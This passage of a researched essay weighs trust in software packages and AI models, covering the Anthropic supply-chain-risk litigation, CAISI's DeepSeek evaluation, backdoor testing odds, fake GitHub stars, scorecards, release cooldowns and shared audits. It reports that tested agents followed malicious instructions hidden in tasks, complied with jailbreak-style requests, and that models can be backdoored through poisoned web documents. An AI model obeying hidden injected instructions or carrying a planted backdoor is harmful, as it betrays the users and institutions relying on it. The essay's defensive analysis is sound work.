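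The government had argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that officials were trying at the same time to find a way to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. This makes it harder to believe that they thought the technology itself was unsafe, but it is consistent with a fear of depending on the supplier, which would grow as the product became more useful.

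Anthropic says in its request for a new hearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA also objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision and overlooked what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind.

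An army has good reason to care whether a supplier can limit a product during an operation, whatever the supplier's motives. But this differs from other supply-chain risks because Anthropic had stated its limits in the contract, while a backdoor is useful to an attacker only while it is secret. A customer can deal with an open restriction by negotiating or by buying from another supplier. Much of the legal argument is about whether a law that mentions sabotage also covers this kind of disagreement.

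In August, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal. The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations.

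Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling was still in force then.

### Holding the weights but distrusting the maker

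A customer who has a model's weights doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw the model. But the weights still contain everything the supplier trained into them, including restrictions the customer dislikes and any backdoor the customer doesn't know about. Users of Chinese open-weight models, for example, have full control of the file, but some of them distrust the company that made it or the government that company answers to.

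The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed malicious instructions hidden in their tasks 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models. The DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly harmful requests that used a common trick for getting around safety training, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did.

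These results are good reasons to be careful about giving the tested models access to email or passwords, but they aren't evidence of a deliberate backdoor, since a company that spent less on safety training would get similar results. DeepSeek has since released newer models. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to succeed, but anyone who doubts the results can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

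A model's country of origin matters mainly because it affects how likely a backdoor is before anyone tests for one. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so a deliberately planted backdoor is a reasonable worry, though nobody has publicly shown one in a Chinese model. Avoiding Chinese laboratories doesn't remove the risk of a backdoor that a laboratory introduces by accident, because an American laboratory can also collect 250 poisoned documents from the web.

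Testing can partly make up for distrust. Suppose a user thinks that a model from a distrusted laboratory has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, and one from a trusted laboratory a 1% chance. The user has the first model tested with a method that catches 80% of backdoors and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0104

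or about 1%. The tested model from the distrusted laboratory is then about as safe in this respect as an untested model from the trusted one. The percentages are invented, and existing detectors would probably do worse against a government that had studied them. If the test caught only 20% of such backdoors, a clean result would lower the risk only from 5% to about 4%.

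## How should a person or an institution choose?

People who choose a package or a model usually judge its publisher by what the download page shows, such as stars, downloads, the age of the project and perhaps an automated score. These signs are useful only if trustworthy publishers show them more often than malicious ones do, so a sign becomes less useful the easier it is to fake.

### Stars, downloads and dates

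Developers often compare GitHub projects by their stars, which users can give to projects they like. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) links 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts to fake-star campaigns, so a high count is weak evidence of quality. A low count can be more informative, because a package that looks like a famous project but has only a handful of stars is probably a copy.

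A high download count also helps to rule out a fake, since the genuine package may have millions of downloads and a new imitation only a few hundred. It does not protect against hijacking, because attackers prefer to hijack packages with many users.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a warning from the security company Checkmarx that attackers can forge the dates and authors of changes in a repository. This can make a new project look old and appear to have respected contributors who never worked on it. The dates on which a registry published each version are better evidence of a project's age, because the registry records them itself. A genuine record can also mislead people, as Jia Tan's did at XZ Utils.

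A package with several maintainers isn't clearly a better choice than a package with one. If one maintainer loses interest, another can fix the next security flaw, but every extra account that can publish is one more for an attacker to steal. Suppose a package has two maintainers, and each account has a 0.1% chance of falling into an attacker's hands this year. The chance that an attacker can publish is about 0.2% if either maintainer can publish alone, but one in a million if every release needs both and the two thefts are independent. The rule for approving releases therefore matters far more than the number of maintainers, but a package's page usually doesn't show it.

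Missing information can also be a warning. Schmid and colleagues asked 11 senior engineers about signs such as a missing signature or a missing link to the source code, and the engineers generally thought them worth knowing about. But many honest packages have the same gaps. Albrecht and Reitmann cite research in which only 58% of PyPI packages and 46% of npm packages had a valid link to their source code, so a user who required a valid link would reject about half of each registry. Schmid and colleagues treat these signs as reasons to look more closely, and warn that a package with none of these signs may still be unsafe.

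### Do automated scores help?

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that runs up to 18 checks on a GitHub project, such as whether a second person reviews changes and whether anybody still maintains the code. Each check gives a mark from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average, with more weight on the checks that cover bigger risks.

Zahan and colleagues found more reported vulnerabilities in packages with higher scores, where they had expected fewer. Across about 2,400 packages from npm and PyPI, each extra point on the overall score was associated with about half an additional reported vulnerability. The relationship was weak, with the score accounting for only 4% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities between packages.

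Zahan and colleagues suggest that popularity explains this result. Projects with good security practices tend to have many users, and more users means more people who look for flaws and report them. The packages in the sample had 72 million downloads on average. But the study didn't control for popularity, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. A package may have no reported vulnerabilities because nobody has examined it. The study doesn't justify avoiding packages with high scores or choosing a package for its score.

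Some of the individual checks are probably more useful than the total score. One looks for unsafe settings in a project's automated builds. Attackers exploited such settings in five of the 18 compromises Valsorda listed. A project with no automated builds also gets full marks on this check, which is fair for the check itself but raises the project's total score even if nobody there has thought about security.

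Albrecht and Reitmann's Dependency Confidence Index combines nine factors into a number between 0 and 1. Ten developers set the weights by comparing the factors in pairs. They gave security the most weight (27.7%) and reputation the least (3.7%). The index measures reputation by GitHub stars and gives full marks at 3,800, so buying fake stars could raise a package's score by at most 0.037.

Albrecht and Reitmann tried the index on 100 of the most depended-upon Python packages and got scores for 92. All 92 got full marks for security, so the factor with the most weight made no difference to the ranking. The factor most closely related to the final score was whether a project used a tool to manage its own dependencies, a yes-or-no question worth almost a tenth of the total. The scores agreed moderately with Scorecard's (a correlation of 0.396, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is not very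 reassuring given what Zahan and colleagues found. The sample included no obscure packages and none known to be malicious, so nobody knows whether the index would give such packages low scores. Albrecht and Reitmann warn against reading a score as a probability of safety.

### Counting what you have to assume

*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works out what a user would have to assume to conclude that a Rust package is safe. Each assumption has a weight, and the tool looks for the set that leads to this conclusion with the lowest total weight.

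In their example, a developer wants to install aho_corasick, written by Alice, which depends on memchr, written by Bob. The developer could just assume that aho_corasick is safe, at a cost of 100. Assuming that it has many downloads (30) and that this makes it safe (20) would cost 50. The cheapest argument goes through the authors:

- Alice is trustworthy (20).
- Bob is trustworthy (5).
- If Bob is trustworthy, memchr is safe (10).
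- If Alice is trustworthy and memchr is safe, aho_corasick is safe (10).

These add up to 45, which the tool reports along with the four assumptions. The list is more useful than the total because it shows the developer that the argument depends on Bob. A developer who doubts Bob can raise the number assigned to trusting him, and once it exceeds 10, the argument from downloads has the lowest total.

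Hassnain and colleagues chose the tool's default costs by trial and error, so these are less principled than the method. The default is 5 for a passed audit or a trusted author and at least 20 for popularity. The tool also does a second calculation for reasons to distrust the package, then combines the two results into a label ranging from safe to critical.

To test the tool, Hassnain and colleagues imitated each of the 100 most downloaded Rust packages by changing its name and author. The tool labelled 73 of the originals safe, but also 25 of the imitations. Those 25 mistakes are less serious because the imitations contained only the original, harmless code. They probably passed because they only did calculations and didn't do things like open files or use the network. A thief would have to add code that does such things, and the tool looks for that code.

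The tool has been tested on only two real incidents. The first involved faster_log, a malicious imitation of fast_log that searched users' log files for cryptocurrency keys. The tool labelled faster_log critical and gave the genuine fast_log a medium warning because it writes files. The second involved serde_yml, a copy of a popular package to which a new maintainer had added low-quality AI-generated code. The tool rated the copy slightly riskier than the original, mainly because the author had changed.

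The tool was much worse at anticipating flaws in honest packages. Hassnain and colleagues hid Rust's database of known vulnerabilities from it and tested it on 592 package versions from that database. It rated most of them safe or low-risk, largely because they were popular. About three quarters of the packages in the database are among the top 10% by downloads, which fits Zahan and colleagues' suggestion that people find more flaws in packages they use more. The tool would also have trouble with hijacking, because a hijacker publishes under the name of an author users already trust.

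### A rule for choosing

None of these scores is a probability of compromise, but a user can start from the base rate for that kind of source and adjust it for what the signs and checks reveal. A simple rule is then to choose the source with the highest value of

benefit − (probability of compromise × loss) − cost of checking

If every source comes out below zero, it is better to install nothing.

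Suppose a novelist wants a model that runs on a laptop and helps with fiction. The options are the original laboratory's chat model, a fine-tune by somebody whose work the novelist has followed for years, and a fine-tune that seems to write slightly better but comes from a week-old account. All the numbers in the table are invented. The probabilities for the two fine-tunes include the probability for the laboratory's model, since a fine-tune can inherit a backdoor from its base model.

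| | Original laboratory | Known individual | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $200 | $260 | $280 |
| Probability of compromise | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Cost of checking | $5 | $15 | $30 |
| Result on an ordinary laptop (loss $10,000) | $194 | $225 | $50 |
| Result in a sandbox (loss $500, extra cost $10) | $185 | $234 | $230 |
| Result with access to email and passwords (loss $50,000) | $190 | $145 | −$750 |

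On an ordinary laptop, the known individual comes out best. But this depends on the 0.2% probability, which is a guess. If the true probability were above about 0.5%, the laboratory's model would be better.

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which a program can't use the network or open personal files. If the novelist runs the model in one, a malicious file can do much less damage. The individual's fine-tune is still the best choice, and it would remain better than the laboratory's model even if its probability of compromise were as high as 10%, so the novelist no longer needs a good estimate of that probability. The new account's fine-tune is now only $4 behind, so the choice between the two fine-tunes depends mostly on which one writes better.

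If the novelist instead lets the model read email and use saved passwords, the laboratory becomes clearly the better choice, even though the models and their probabilities haven't changed. Reducing the possible loss is often the best approach, because users can control the loss but can hardly affect the probability.

A sandbox is worth having when the probability of compromise is higher than its extra cost divided by the amount it takes off the loss:

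$10 / ($10,000 − $500) ≈ 0.1%

So the novelist only has to judge whether the risk is above about one in a thousand. The risk from the laboratory's model is below that, so the sandbox is not quite worth using.

The rule has some gaps. It treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 the same as a certain loss of $100, which is wrong for somebody who can't afford to lose $10,000. It leaves out harm to other people unless the user adds it to the loss, and malware often uses one victim's accounts to reach the next. A sandbox also doesn't protect a user who acts on a model's bad advice.

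### Isolation and exact versions

A sandbox for packages has to cover installation too. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a scanner that found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI. Of the malicious packages analyzed in the paper, 94.4% attacked during installation, before anybody had used them. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* recommends turning off installation scripts on build machines where possible.

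insanitybit recommends that a program with access to secrets shouldn't also have free access to the network, so that malware can't send a stolen password anywhere. For models, the equivalent precautions are to choose a weights-only format such as safetensors and to refuse to run scripts from the model's repository.

A developer who has checked a package should also make sure that the next installation fetches the same code. Many JavaScript projects specify a range of versions, and Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) points out that they can then accept a later release automatically. A *lockfile* prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, usually with its hash.

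*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. An attacker publishes a harmless Python script that names a dependency but no version. When somebody reviews the script, the dependency is harmless too, or doesn't exist yet. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, and the script downloads it the next time it runs. No reviewer could have found the malware, because there wasn't any at the time. Specifying an exact version in the script would have prevented the attack with almost no effort.

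A fixed version also keeps its flaws, however, so somebody has to decide when to update.

### Waiting a few days

Many projects use Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates when new versions of a project's dependencies come out. Such a tool can propose a malicious release within minutes of its publication, so several now have a *cooldown*, a minimum age that a release must reach before the tool will use it. GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (July 2026) that Dependabot would wait three days by default.

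The best evidence for waiting before installing a new release comes from Santos-Grueiro's study of 41 malicious releases that attackers published with stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40, so most of the benefit comes from the first day.

GitHub cites a review of 21 well-known incidents that found a similar pattern. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which appears to be that review, lists exposure times of about four hours for Axios and one day for Nx, a build tool. Datadog gives about four hours for Nx, but a three-day wait would have been long enough by either figure.

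Both samples consist of known attacks, and waiting works best against attacks that people notice quickly. GitHub says waiting does little against sabotage by a maintainer or a backdoor that stays dormant. The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have stopped it. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their malware until the usual waiting period is over. Waiting may also be less effective for commercial software, since Google's threat researchers report that malicious open-source packages are often discovered much faster than traditional supply-chain compromises.

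Few projects delayed updates to new releases before a delay became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 adopted such a delay, called a cooldown, between July 2025 and April 2026, usually of seven days. Another project tried to set a four-day wait but used the wrong name for the setting, so it didn't wait at all. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

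The delay also varies widely between tools. *Package managers need to cool down* reports that Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days before its tool proposes an upgrade. Visual Studio Code waits two hours before it updates an extension automatically, and doesn't wait at all for some large publishers. The malicious version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension was live for about 25 hours, so a two-hour wait would have made little difference.

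### What waiting costs

Waiting can also delay a security fix. Dependabot avoids most of this problem by proposing security updates immediately. But an update counts as a security update only after somebody has published a warning about the flaw, so a fix that a maintainer releases before the warning is delayed like any other new version.

Developers who use Bundler, the package manager for Ruby, have to set the wait to zero themselves when they need an urgent fix. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has a known flaw.

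A three-day cooldown is short compared with the delays developers cause themselves. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at Java projects that used Dependabot's security updates. In 542 cases, 63.8% of the fixes went in more than 30 days late and 46.9% more than 90 days late. Dependabot can propose an update, but a developer still has to accept it. A team that worries about missing fixes would gain more by accepting security updates promptly than by giving up the cooldown.

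### Does somebody have to install it first?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to get hacked first. If everybody waited, nobody would discover the malware, and it would still be there when the wait ended.

GitHub answers that security researchers and automated scanners examine new releases without depending on them, and that a cooldown gives them more time to do so. Some evidence supports this. Outside researchers noticed the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes, and scanners find many fake packages on the day they appear. However, a user was the first to report the LiteLLM malware. So waiting would probably still work if everybody did it, but some attacks would last longer.

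*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that the registry, rather than each user, do the waiting. The registry would hold each new release for a few days before offering it to the public. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could examine it, and the registry could notify all the package's maintainers, one of whom might reply that they never made a release. Debian already does something similar. Its new packages normally wait two to ten days before moving from the unstable collection to the testing one.

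Having the registry hold new releases in a queue seems better than asking millions of developers to configure their own tools. It would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and make a stolen password less useful. But it would also delay every legitimate release, and the registry would have to decide which urgent fixes can skip the queue. The essay suggests charging companies for faster reviews, which could help pay for the staff.

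### Sharing the work of checking

Developers who wait before using a release usually don't know whether anybody has looked at it. Shared audits record who examined which version and what they concluded. Cargo vet, a tool from Mozilla, checks that every Rust package in a project has an audit from the project's own team or from an organisation the team has chosen to trust. Google, Mozilla and the Bytecode Alliance publish audits that others can use. A reviewer who has approved one version needs to examine only the changes in the next.

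In Cargo crev, individual reviewers sign their reviews, and users choose which reviewers to trust. Users can also accept people those reviewers trust, although that trust should weaken with each step.

An audit is much better evidence of safety than a download count, because an auditor examines the code specifically to judge whether it is safe. But an audit covers only the versions examined, and the auditor can miss things. If ten companies all import the same audit from Google, they are relying on a single audit. Hassnain and colleagues use cargo vet's audits as an input to their tool, but they don't test how often the audits are right.

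### What an institution can add

An institution can make these practices the default for all its staff, usually through an internal mirror, a private copy of the packages that staff may use. A security team can then apply the waiting period once for everyone, refuse packages that fail its checks, and look up which projects use a package that turns out to be malicious.

The mirror has to copy removals as well as new releases. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports that major public mirrors of PyPI still held more than 4,500 malicious packages, which people had downloaded over 200,000 times. An institution that copied one of these mirrors could keep installing malware long after it was removed from PyPI.

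A mirror's rules also apply to AI coding agents, which now choose many dependencies themselves. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared changes that agents and people proposed to popular projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable version, a fixed one was already available. The two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, so this doesn't prove that agents are more careless, but a mirror could block vulnerable versions for both.

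An institution with more money can rebuild packages from their source code instead of using the published files. This would have kept out the malicious versions of Axios and TanStack, but it requires staff who can keep hundreds of builds working. Most institutions would probably do better to rebuild only the packages that could do the most damage.

Commercial suppliers will also accept some conditions in a contract. Useful ones include prompt notice of a break-in or a change of ownership, a list of components, and a right to refuse automatic updates. An institution that wants similar promises from a volunteer will probably have to pay for them.

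### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies mainly to manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Its timetable has required them since 11 September 2026 to send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.

The Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their products' security risks and take care in choosing components from others, including open-source ones. They will also have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and keep a list of at least the product's direct dependencies, though they needn't publish the list. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

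Under the Act, foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as having a written security policy. Volunteers who publish code without making money from it have no duties, and neither do the people who install it. A company must still answer for the free packages in its products.

US federal rules mostly concern software that the government buys. As Zahan and colleagues mention, a 2022 White House memorandum required suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026. Each agency now decides what evidence to ask for based on the risk, and can still ask for the old declaration. A private American company that wants similar assurances from its suppliers generally has to negotiate them itself.
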